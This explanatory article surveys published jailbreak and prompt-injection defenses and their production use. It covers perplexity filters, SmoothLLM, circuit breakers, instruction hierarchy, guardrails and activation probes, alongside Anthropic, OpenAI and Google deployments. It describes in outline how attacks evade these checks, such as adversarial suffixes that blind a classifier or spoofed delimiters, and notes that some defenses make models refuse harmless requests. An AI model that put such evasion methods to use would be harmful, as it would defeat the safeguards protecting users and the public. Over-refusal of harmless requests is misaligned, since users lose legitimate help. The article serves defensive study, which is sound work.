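# Why most published jailbreak defenses are never adopted in production

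## Jailbreaks, defenses and what counts as adoption

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write answers to whatever a user types. The companies that train these models also train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Researchers publish many defenses against jailbreaks, from filters that read the user's message to changes in how a developer trains the model. Only a few of those defenses have a visible link to a product. Companies disclose only part of what they run, and "using a defense" can mean several things, so the small number of visible links doesn't show that companies ignore most of the research.

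### How a request passes through a product

A chat product is a chain of programs that includes the model. The product usually checks the user's message, combines it with a system prompt and sends both to the model. The model writes its answer word by word, an output check reads it, and the company monitors the account over days or months. A defense can be added at any of these stages.

An input check is a type of guardrail, which is a classifier or rule that runs beside the model and can block an input or an output. A classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that sorts text into classes, here "harmless" and "suspect". When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers screened every prompt before the model received it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, some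 test prompts were refused and others were sent to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, and Fable 5 was the version with safeguards for the general public.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company writes and places ahead of the user's message. A defense here can be as simple as a few sentences. The company can also change the prompt during use. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply.

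Developers can also apply defenses to the model itself. They can train it on examples of attacks so that it learns to refuse them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. They can attach an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical states while it runs.

Streaming, or word-by-word output, makes answers harder to check. Waiting for the complete answer leaves the user with a blank screen, but showing text sooner means the user may read something forbidden before the check finishes. Microsoft offers Azure OpenAI customers a choice. By default, the service holds text back and releases it in checked chunks. In asynchronous mode, text appears at once and the filter stops it afterwards, with a warning signal guaranteed within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release,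 describes another arrangement for higher-risk uses. When activation classifiers detect patterns that suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream, and a separate check either blocks the answer or lets it resume.

OpenAI also scans the messages in all conversations with a cascade, in which a fast classifier sends only suspicious cases to a second check that uses more compute. The classifier detects only whether the conversation touches on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. If it does, a language model trained for the purpose, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, identifies which category of threat the response belongs to, if any, and blocks high-risk responses.

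Account monitoring can catch misuse that no check on a single answer can. OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that one message may seem harmless while a pattern across conversations does not. Automated tools flag accounts, trained staff read the flagged material in context, and the company can ban the user, who can appeal. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries, which helps it find misuse that shows only in aggregate. Research on guardrails tends to work on a smaller scale. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, sorts them by whether they act before, during or after the model's run, and by whether they examine single words, whole messages or a whole conversation, but it has no category for reviewing an account's history.

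### Who attacks whom

Jailbreaking is closely related to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or email, turn it against its own user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a jailbreak, in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer, from a prompt injection, in which an outsider works against the intent of the user. For example, someone who coaxes a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison is jailbreaking it. If someone asks an assistant to summarize an email and it forwards private files because of an instruction in the email, that person is the victim of a prompt injection.

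The difference between jailbreaks and prompt injections matters for defenses because an input check that covers only what the user types will miss an instruction that arrives inside a web page. Nasr and colleagues note that jailbreaks usually concern content that is harmful to the public, while prompt injections harm particular users by leaking their data or deleting their files.

People have confused prompt injection with jailbreaking for years. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. Usage is still unsettled. OpenAI calls it "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override the instructions of the system or the developer, and "indirect" when the instructions come from third-party content. By the definitions above, only the indirect kind is prompt injection, and the direct kind is closer to a jailbreak. Several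 studies test both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues attacked defenses against both, and Wang and colleagues tested whether jailbreak guardrails also protect against prompt injections. The following sections therefore label which attack each result concerns.

### How researchers measure a defense

Any test should begin with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. Suppose a company wants to test a guardrail against an ordinary customer who wants usable answers to forbidden questions, sees only the product's replies, and will try each question at most ten times. The testers collect 100 forbidden requests and 1,000 ordinary ones.

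They start with static attacks, which predate the defense and which testers reuse unchanged. They combine each forbidden request with a jailbreak from an old public collection and send it once. Four of the 100 get the forbidden answer, so the attack success rate is 4%. They also send the 1,000 ordinary requests, and the guardrail blocks 20. The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a defense blocks, is therefore 2%.

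Next they try adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises to beat the particular defense under test. The testers read each refusal, change the wording and try again, up to ten times per request. They get forbidden answers to 70 of the 100 requests, so the attack success rate against the same guardrail is now 70%. Some of the rise comes from the extra tries alone, which is why a careful study reports how many the attacker had. If the testers needed 700 attempts in total, they could also correctly report a rate of 10% (70 successes in 700 attempts), because attack success rate can mean the share of attempts or the share of harmful requests that succeed. One paper's 10% and another's 70% may therefore differ because the papers count success differently.

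Published figures also need care because they depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak test, a model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*. For prompt injection, OpenAI reports that attackers on one outside benchmark succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time with 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures would be lower with a single attempt.

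Static scores depend heavily on where the attacks came from. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models had written to get past its GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI cautions that the low scores are expected because the attacks were designed to beat earlier models. It ran the tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in the product.

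"Success" is also hard to define. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that "harmful" has no formal definition, and that researchers commonly use another language model to judge it. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defense that filters answers with a program similar to the judge can also get a near-perfect score without stopping the attacks the judge misses.

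Researchers and companies that use the same terms can have quite different threat models. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: an attacker who can inspect the whole model, one who sees the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and one who sees only the finished text. At every level they assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, as is standard in computer security, because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. For biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single response that slips past one layer of defense, because it thinks a real attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make that help harder to get.

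Companies pay special attention to the universal jailbreak, one attack strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a domain. Xander Davies, whose team tests models together with the leading developers, measures progress by how long his team needs to find one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5, he compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak took about 10 minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one. His team still broke every model it tried. Neither model is secure by a yes-or-no standard, but the difference is large for a company that wants to wear attackers down.

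### What it means to adopt a defense

Adoption means that a product open to outside users runs the published defense or a reimplementation of its mechanism. Experiments inside a laboratory and approving citations don't count.

Adoption is clearest when a product runs the published code or model. In a looser sense, a company also adopts a defense when it rebuilds the mechanism under another name. For example, the activation classifiers in OpenAI's pipeline do the job of an activation probe, and OpenAI describes its safety reasoner as "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard", a model it has released for others to run. Such similarity is good evidence that a company uses a mechanism, but it doesn't reliably show that the mechanism came from a particular paper.

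A defense can also be in production but cover very little of what users ask. OpenAI pauses the stream only in higher-risk uses. Davies found that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak on a limited set of biological requests, but about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. He attributed the difference to companies concentrating their effort on the biological requests.

Many defenses have no public trace in any product, but some may still be in use. Companies have a security reason to keep quiet. OpenAI, for example, publishes a summary of an internal report on its safeguards and withholds details that could help attackers. Rando and colleagues observe that developers of closed models update them without announcing it and may combine several defenses in one system, so outsiders cannot be sure what they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes professional testers who had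 direct access but could not readily tell whether Claude Fable 5 or a weaker model had answered them. Such testers would have little chance of working out which paper a filter came from.

If a company describes its defense layers at length but never mentions a particular mechanism, that mechanism is probably not central to the product. Outsiders can infer very little when a company publishes nothing. The claim that "most" published defenses go unused therefore combines the claim that most have left no public trace, which anyone can check, with the claim that most of those without a trace are unused, which outsiders can only infer.

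### Two kinds of adopter

The developer who trains a model can change every part of the pipeline. A company that builds on someone else's model, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot, typically sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. Wang and colleagues make this distinction in their survey by separating guardrails that need access to a model's internals ("white-box") from those that don't ("black-box").

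| Where the defense sits | Developer of the model | Company building on another firm's model |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Can install | Can install its own or use the platform's |
| System prompt | Can write | Can write for its own application |
| Training of the model | Controls | Mostly out of reach |
| Internal states | Can read | Out of reach unless it runs an open model itself |
| Streaming | Can pause or delay | Can delay what its users see |
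| Output check | Can install | Can install its own or use the platform's |
| Account monitoring | Sees traffic from many customers | Sees only its own users |

Application builders often get some defenses without choosing them. Microsoft, for instance, supplies content filtering with its Azure OpenAI service and separately monitors for abuse. Builders can also add their own measures. Anthropic's help page *API Safeguards Tools* suggests requiring users to sign up, suspending repeat offenders, limiting users to a fixed set of prompts, turning on extra filters that Anthropic provides for free, and setting up human review. Most of these are ordinary administrative measures. A bank that limits its chatbot to a few kinds of question, for example, gives users much less opportunity to jailbreak it, without adopting a defense from a research paper.

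Responsibility can also pass back and forth between the two. For example, OpenAI lets its business customers attach an identifier to each end user so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole application.

### Why a defense might go unused

Six explanations are worth testing against the evidence. They can overlap. For example, a stricter classifier usually stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, so fixing one problem may cause another. The explanations may also apply differently to developers and application builders.

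- The defense is too slow or needs too much computation. The company pays for the check on every request, including the harmless ones, and users feel the delay.
- It has too many false positives. Attacks may be so rare in real traffic that even a low rate produces more wrong blocks than right ones. Wang and colleagues say that evaluations frequently overlook both this and computing cost, while Anthropic says its own classifiers must keep both down across trillions of words and word fragments.
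- Attackers break it too easily. This cannot be a matter of perfection, because OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of the present kind and deploys safeguards anyway. The question is whether a defense adds enough work for the attacker to justify its cost.
- It is aimed at the wrong threat. A paper may show that a defense stops rude or mildly harmful answers to single questions, when the company's concern is a patient attacker who needs help over weeks, or a prompt injection that empties a customer's mailbox.
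- The adopter cannot install it. A method that retrains the model or reads its internal states is useless to a firm that only sends and receives text.
- Turning it into a product is nobody's job. Someone has to rewrite research code as a reliable service and keep it working when the model changes. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. A researcher who has moved on to the next paper will not do that work, and a small company may have no one who can.

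## How the main published defenses work

A defense's mechanism largely determines who can install it and how much it costs to run. The mechanism also relies on assumptions about the attacker, which the original papers don't always state. Most of those papers date from 2023 and 2024 and tested models that companies have since replaced, so the mechanisms will stay relevant longer than the scores.

Many early defenses responded to greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack that adds a string of tokens, the words or word fragments that language models read and write, to the end of a forbidden request. The added string makes the model more likely to comply. It is usually gibberish that a person would notice at once, and several defenses try to detect or exploit this oddness.

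### Checking or altering the input

A perplexity filter measures how improbable a prompt is according to a language model. For a prompt of *n* tokens, the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the standard formula:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and if each probability is 1/5,000, it is 5,000.

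In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests in ordinary English. The filter therefore lets all of those requests through. It only detects gibberish, so the model's own training has to handle forbidden requests in plain words.

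A short run of gibberish can have little effect on the perplexity of a long prompt. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 gibberish tokens with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 35. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which scores the prompt ten tokens at a time, so a window that falls inside the gibberish still scores 5,000.

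The filter relies on the attacker's text being hard to read. To simulate an attacker who knows about the filter, Jain and colleagues gave the attack program a second goal of keeping perplexity low. The programs of the time could not meet both goals well, but an attacker who writes ordinary sentences avoids this problem. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, in tests on prompt injection, the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produced readable text. The filter can also block harmless prompts, because code, web addresses and mathematics tend to have high perplexity. Jain and colleagues found that it flagged about one ordinary instruction in ten. They considered that rate too high for outright blocking and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defenses.

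SmoothLLM alters the prompt instead of scoring it. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that GCG strings are brittle: changing a tenth of the characters could cut the attack's success rate below 1%. Their defense uses this in five steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt, usually 20 or fewer.
2. Randomly change *q* percent of the characters in each copy.
3. Send every copy to the model and collect the answers.
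4. Have a judge mark each answer 1 if it looks like a successful jailbreak and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Take a vote, and return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the result.

The vote is:

V = 1 if (1/N) · Σ JB(answerⱼ) > γ, and V = 0 otherwise

JB is the judge's score and γ is the margin, normally 1/2. The defense uses several copies because one random change may miss the characters the attack depends on. If each altered copy independently has an 80% chance of stopping the attack, a vote among ten copies stops it 99.4% of the time.

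A user whose program has stopped responding might make the harmless request "How do I kill a frozen Python process?" The request has 38 characters, so at *q* = 10 the defense changes three of them in each copy. One copy might read "How do I kilt a frozen Pythqn pro7ess?" and another "Hoq do I kill a fr9zen Python procesz?" If the model answers ten such copies, eight answers might explain how to stop the program, one might refuse because the garbled text seems to be about killing something, and one might ask the user to rephrase.

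The answer the user sees now depends on the judge. If the judge checks for harmful content, all ten answers score 0 and the vote is 0. The defense then picks any of the ten, so the user has a one-in-five chance of getting the refusal or the request to rephrase. If the judge only checks for refusals, nine answers score 1, the average is 0.9 and the vote is 1. The defense picks one of those nine, so the user won't get the refusal but may still get the request to rephrase. With either judge, the company has paid for ten answers to show one, and that one responds to a misspelled question. Robey and colleagues found that with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

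SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee assumes that an attack fails exactly when at least *k* characters of the added string change. This is a reasonable approximation for gibberish, but a persuasive story in plain English still works with a few typos. In the paper's own tests, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%, but on two of the models, Vicuna and GPT-4, it only halved the success rate of an attack that writes readable prompts. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random typos with rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning.

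Erase-and-check offers a stronger guarantee against a narrower set of attacks. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) builds the defense on a filter that labels text harmful or safe. The defense runs the filter on the whole prompt, then erases tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each erasure, until it has erased *d* tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

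Suppose an attacker adds 15 tokens to a harmful request, and the defense checks versions of the prompt with up to *d* = 20 tokens erased. After 15 erasures, only the original request is left. If the filter recognizes that request as harmful, the defense blocks the prompt, whatever the 15 tokens were. Kumar and colleagues call this guarantee a certificate. The defense's accuracy against attacks of this form is therefore at least as high as the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which was 92% on AdvBench with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% on 120 test requests with a small trained classifier.

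The certificate covers only attacks that add tokens to a request the filter already recognizes. An attacker who rewords the request, or spreads it over several messages, is outside it. Protection against tokens in other positions also quickly becomes expensive. For a prompt of 30 tokens, these are the numbers of texts the filter may have to check:

- 21, if the attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end.
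- 411, if the attacker inserts one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere.
- More than 768,000, if the attacker scatters up to six tokens through the prompt.

Each additional check can also mistakenly flag a harmless prompt. Kumar and colleagues propose faster versions, including one that checks a random sample of the erasures, but these lose the certificate.

### Adding instructions to the prompt

A company can also leave the user's text alone and add its own. The simplest version is the self-reminder, a few sentences that remind the model to answer responsibly. Xie, Yi and colleagues proposed it in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (2023). According to the survey *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024), the technique works through the system prompt and addresses jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. It relies on the model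 refusing once reminded of its rules. An attacker can get around it by disguising the request so that the model doesn't recognize it as forbidden.

Robust prompt optimization (RPO) replaces the hand-written reminder with a string of tokens that a program finds by search. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, set up the search as a contest between an attacker and a defender. Each side has a loss, a number that it tries to make small:

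attack loss = −log p(harmful answer | prompt)

safe loss = −log p(refusal | prompt)

The program begins with a defensive string and a set of harmful requests. For each request, it tries a pool of jailbreaks with the string in place and keeps the most dangerous one, meaning the one with the lowest attack loss. It then edits the string one token at a time to lower the safe loss against those jailbreaks. For each edit, it shortlists replacements using the model's gradients, which estimate how each replacement would change the loss. It then tries a random sample from the shortlist and keeps the best. The program repeats this cycle many times, but selects new jailbreaks only at intervals because generating them takes a lot of compute.

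The product then appends the finished string to every prompt. The search requires some model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Zhou and colleagues report that strings found on open models also work on closed ones such as GPT-4, so a company without access to the weights could still use them. They assume an attacker can try different jailbreaks until one works but cannot alter the text the product adds. The basic proposition in their theory shows only that the string does not increase the attacker's success rate on the requests and attacks used in the search.

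Spotlighting is a defense against prompt injection. A model receives the developer's instructions and an outside document as one stream of text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposes marking the document so that the model can tell the two apart. A system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything inside the document. The paper tests three kinds of marking.

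- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the document. It is the easiest to add, but an attacker who learns the symbols can write them into the document and appear to end it early. Hines and colleagues advise against it.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, as in "the^report^covers^March". The marking runs through the whole text, so it doesn't depend on a boundary.
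- Encoding rewrites the entire document in a standard code such as base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has to decode it while doing the task. GPT-4 managed this well, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes that hurt its work.

In a summarization test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, datamarking reduced the attack success rate from about 50% to 3.1%. The test was static and not very demanding, because all 1,000 documents contained variations on one simple injected instruction to reply with a particular keyword.

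Spotlighting assumes that the attacker controls the document but not the user's message. This makes it unsuitable for jailbreaks.

### Training the model

Training defenses change the model's weights so that it resists attacks without a separate check. Circuit breakers are a well-known example. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary refusal training teaches a model to refuse but leaves it able to produce the harmful answer if an attacker gets it past the refusal. Their method is designed to disrupt the model as it produces that answer.

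As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, the internal state. Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy by adding a small set of adjustable weights. They then compare the two copies on the same text. With *h* for the original model's internal state and *h′* for the new model's, the training uses two losses:

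rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), on harmful examples

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖, on harmless examples

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering the rerouting loss pushes the new model's state away from the original state that led to the harmful answer, until the two are at right angles. The maximum with 0 keeps training from pushing them further apart. The retain loss is the distance between the two models' states on harmless text, so lowering it keeps the new model close to the original there.

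The total at training step *t*, out of *T* steps, is:

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

The constant α sets the overall scale. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and shifts until the two losses have equal weight at the last step.

The examples matter as much as the formula. A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely enters the state that Zou and colleagues wanted to disrupt. They therefore removed the requests from many harmful examples and kept only the answers, which put the model in the state it would be in after a successful jailbreak. The harmless set included normal conversations and innocent questions that sound dangerous. For Llama 3, they also added refusals so the model would not lose its ability to refuse.

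Training circuit breakers requires few assumptions about how the attacker will word the prompt, but the developer must know which content to prevent. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm and tested on others, protection depended largely on how similar the categories were. They also limited their claims to single-turn conversations. Their tests included attackers who could manipulate the model's internal numbers directly, and *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon reported a 100% success rate for a modified attack of that type. Such an attack requires access to the model's weights, so the result doesn't show what a customer could do through a chat window.

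The instruction hierarchy trains a model to rank its sources of instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) puts the developer's system message at the top, the user's message below it, and the output of tools, such as web pages, at the bottom. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones and ignore it if it conflicts with them. If the model cannot continue while ignoring the instruction, it should refuse. For instance, a car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a user asks, but should not agree to sell a car for a dollar.

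Wallace and colleagues generated separate training data for compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest rank. For conflicting ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. In tasks such as summarizing, they generated answers with a model that was explicitly warned not to follow instructions in the text. They discarded the answers in which the model followed the injected instructions anyway, and trained on the rest with the warning removed.

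Instruction-hierarchy training assumes that an attacker can write only in a lower-ranked part of the model's input. It suits prompt injection well, and Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction found on a web page as conflicting. It suits jailbreaks less well, because a forbidden request often contradicts nothing in the system message. Wallace and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the training data to see whether the training would carry over, and reported that it improved robustness to them by more than 30%. The training also made the model refuse some harmless requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five ranks and treats some violations as more severe than others during training.

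Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Earlier methods used such rules to label good and bad answers, then trained the model on the labels, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a process that teaches the text of the rules directly:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
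2. Put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, give the model test requests, and record its reasoning and answers.
3. Remove the rules from the recorded examples and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules itself.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can see the rules scores the answers.

The approach targets attackers who disguise their requests. In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a forbidden request in a simple cipher. The model decodes it in its reasoning, recognizes the trick, recalls the policy and refuses. This works only if the model can recognize the disguised request and has a rule that covers it. Other developers can imitate the method without access to OpenAI's data. *STAR-1* (2025) built a training set of about 1,000 examples from AI companies' published safety policies and from reasoning written by the open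 model DeepSeek-R1.

### Guardrails

Llama Guard is a guardrail built from the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 language model, which has seven billion weights. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained it on examples from a set of 13,997 labeled prompts and answers.

Llama Guard receives a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's message or the model's answer. The original list had six categories, including violence and hate, illegal weapons, and criminal planning. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. If it judges the text unsafe, it lists the violated categories on a second line. The probability of the first token also serves as a score, so a company can set its own threshold. Because the categories are part of the input, a company can change its policy by editing them instead of retraining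 Llama Guard.

Llama Guard handles the question about the frozen Python process in far fewer steps than SmoothLLM. It checks the unaltered question once against the list of categories. Suppose it assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0.04, perhaps because of the word "kill", and the company blocks anything above 0.5. The question passes, and the main model writes one normal answer. Llama Guard then checks the question and answer together, assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0.01, and the user gets the answer. The company has paid for one answer and two short checks. If the first score had been 0.6, the user would have received a block message and the main model would not have run.

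Some guardrails are much smaller. BERT-type detectors belong to a family of compact language models that read a whole text and output a label instead of writing a reply. Kumar and colleagues used one called DistilBERT as the fast filter in erase-and-check. They trained it on harmful requests from AdvBench and on safe prompts, including safe prompts with pieces missing. The detector computes one number for "harmful" and one for "safe" and converts them into probabilities:

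p(harmful) = exp(z_harmful) / (exp(z_harmful) + exp(z_safe))

If the question about Python scored −1 for harmful and 3 for safe, the probability of harm would be about 0.02, and the detector would let it through. Such a detector takes little compute, but its categories are fixed, so a company with a new policy has to collect new examples and retrain it.

Both types depend on the guardrail still detecting harmful text after an attacker has altered it. An attacker who can test prompts against the guardrail may find wording that gets past it. When Kumar and colleagues used a version of GCG to attack their DistilBERT filter without the erasing procedure, 12 added tokens reduced its detection rate to zero. Checking the answer makes the attacker's task harder, because the answer has to be useful to the attacker and also get past the guardrail.

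### Reading the model's internal states

The basic activation probe is linear and estimates the probability *p* that the text is harmful:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The list *h* holds the model's internal state at one layer for one token. Training produces a list of weights *w*, of the same length, and a constant *b*. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by the matching weight, sums the results and adds *b*. The function σ turns this total into a probability. The model has already computed *h* to write its answer, so the probe needs only this small calculation for each token.

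Zou and colleagues tested probes as an alternative to circuit breakers, using the same harmful and harmless examples. They ran the probe on every token of the answer, and if the score for any token exceeded the threshold, the system stopped and showed a refusal. On Llama 3, the average attack success rate over five settings fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a probe with two hidden layers, and 3.1% with circuit breakers.

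The attackers in that test didn't know about the probe or try to evade it, so they were weaker than the attackers considered in most of the paper. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can generally defeat probes easily. They suggest that checking throughout the answer helps, because the attacker then has to keep the model's internal state looking harmless from the first token to the last.

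### Access and extra calls

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* that retraining requires most of a defense's work up front, and that the developer has to repeat this work for each model. Many of the alternatives do their work on every request instead. In the table, a call is one run of a language model or classifier beyond the single run that an unprotected product needs. Calls are not all equal, since a small detector uses far less computation than the main model.

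| Family | Defense | Access needed | Extra model calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformation | Perplexity filter | Output probabilities, from the protected model or a separate one | 0 if the protected model supplies the probabilities, otherwise 1 |
| Input transformation | SmoothLLM | Text only | *N* − 1, so up to about 19, plus *N* more if the judge is also a model |
| Input transformation | Erase-and-check | Text only | *d* + 1 filter calls for added endings, and far more for other positions |
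| Prompting | Self-reminder | Text only | 0 |
| Prompting | RPO | Text only in use, but weights of some model to find the string | 0 |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Text only | 0 |
| Training | Circuit breakers | Weights | 0 |
| Training | Instruction hierarchy | Weights | 0 |
| Training | Deliberative alignment | Weights | 0, but the model writes out its reasoning before the answer |
| Guardrail | Llama Guard | Text only | 1 for the prompt and 1 for the answer |
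| Guardrail | BERT-type detector | Text only | 1 small call for each text it checks |
| Internal monitoring | Activation probe | Weights, to read the internal states | 0, apart from a small calculation for each token |

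## What the public record shows about deployed defenses

Company documents show that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use guardrails and activation probes in their products. When these documents identify where a defense came from, it is usually the company's own research. They contain much less information about the many defenses that outside researchers have proposed. A detailed 2026 count of adoption covers AI agents more than chatbots.

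### Defenses that developers run themselves

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cascade that begins with a linear activation probe on all traffic. If the probe flags an exchange, a second stage that combines probe and classifier makes the final decision. Anthropic deployed the system for one month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reports that it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

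In the post, Anthropic does not list the models that the system protects today. Its figure of about 1% for extra computation is what the system would add if Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the system blocked anything during that month or ran as a shadow deployment, in which a company records a defense's verdicts on live traffic without acting on them. But classifiers screened every prompt sent to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so Anthropic does use the general approach in a public product.

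OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra documents two comparable mechanisms, the activation classifiers and the safety reasoner. Outsiders can run models similar to the safety reasoner, called gpt-oss-safeguard, which classify text under whatever policy the user supplies. However, OpenAI trained these models without additional biological or cybersecurity data, and those are the fields in which it uses the safety reasoner. A company that runs gpt-oss-safeguard therefore gets the same kind of mechanism but may not get the same performance.

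Google's clearest statement is in the research paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), which says its findings "informed the successful deployment" of probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Since the paper says only that its findings "informed" the deployment, the deployed probes may differ from every design it describes, although the mechanism is the same.

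Google then released Gemini 4 Argon, its latest frontier model. On October 13, 2026, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented Google's approach to the model's safety and security. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report on that post, lists three layers that work against jailbreaks in real time:

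- The first analyzes the request and the context of the conversation.
- The second uses internal components to detect inputs that only seem harmless.
- The third monitors the model's reasoning and breaks off a conversation that becomes dangerous.

Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells guardrails, describes the same three layers in more technical terms. Smaller models do the first check, activation probes do the second, and the monitoring in the third can cut off an agent mid-stream. The post places all three within Google's safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, a limit the Italian report does not mention. If Future AGI is right, only the model's own training and whatever filters the application uses defend against a jailbreak aimed at, say, harassment.

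The structure of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) fits the narrower reading. Its chapter on misuse safeguards evaluates coverage and resistance to attack in two areas, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Earlier chapters separately cover model training, safeguards during use, account enforcement and "trusted access".

Under trusted access, some customers get the model on different terms, so whether a defense applies can depend on who is using the model. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google first gave Argon to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. According to Punto Informatico, this exclusive access lasted about two weeks, and Google widened the program when it released the model to everyone. Anthropic made a similar split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

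Google also works on the model itself. On its *Responsibility & Safety* page, it describes automated red-teaming, in which an internal team constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses. Google says this work has significantly improved protection against indirect prompt injection when Gemini uses tools. It makes no comparable claim about jailbreaks on that page.

### Defenses that customers can turn on

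A bank that builds a chatbot on Gemini can choose from a menu of defenses. Google Cloud lists the options together with their drawbacks:

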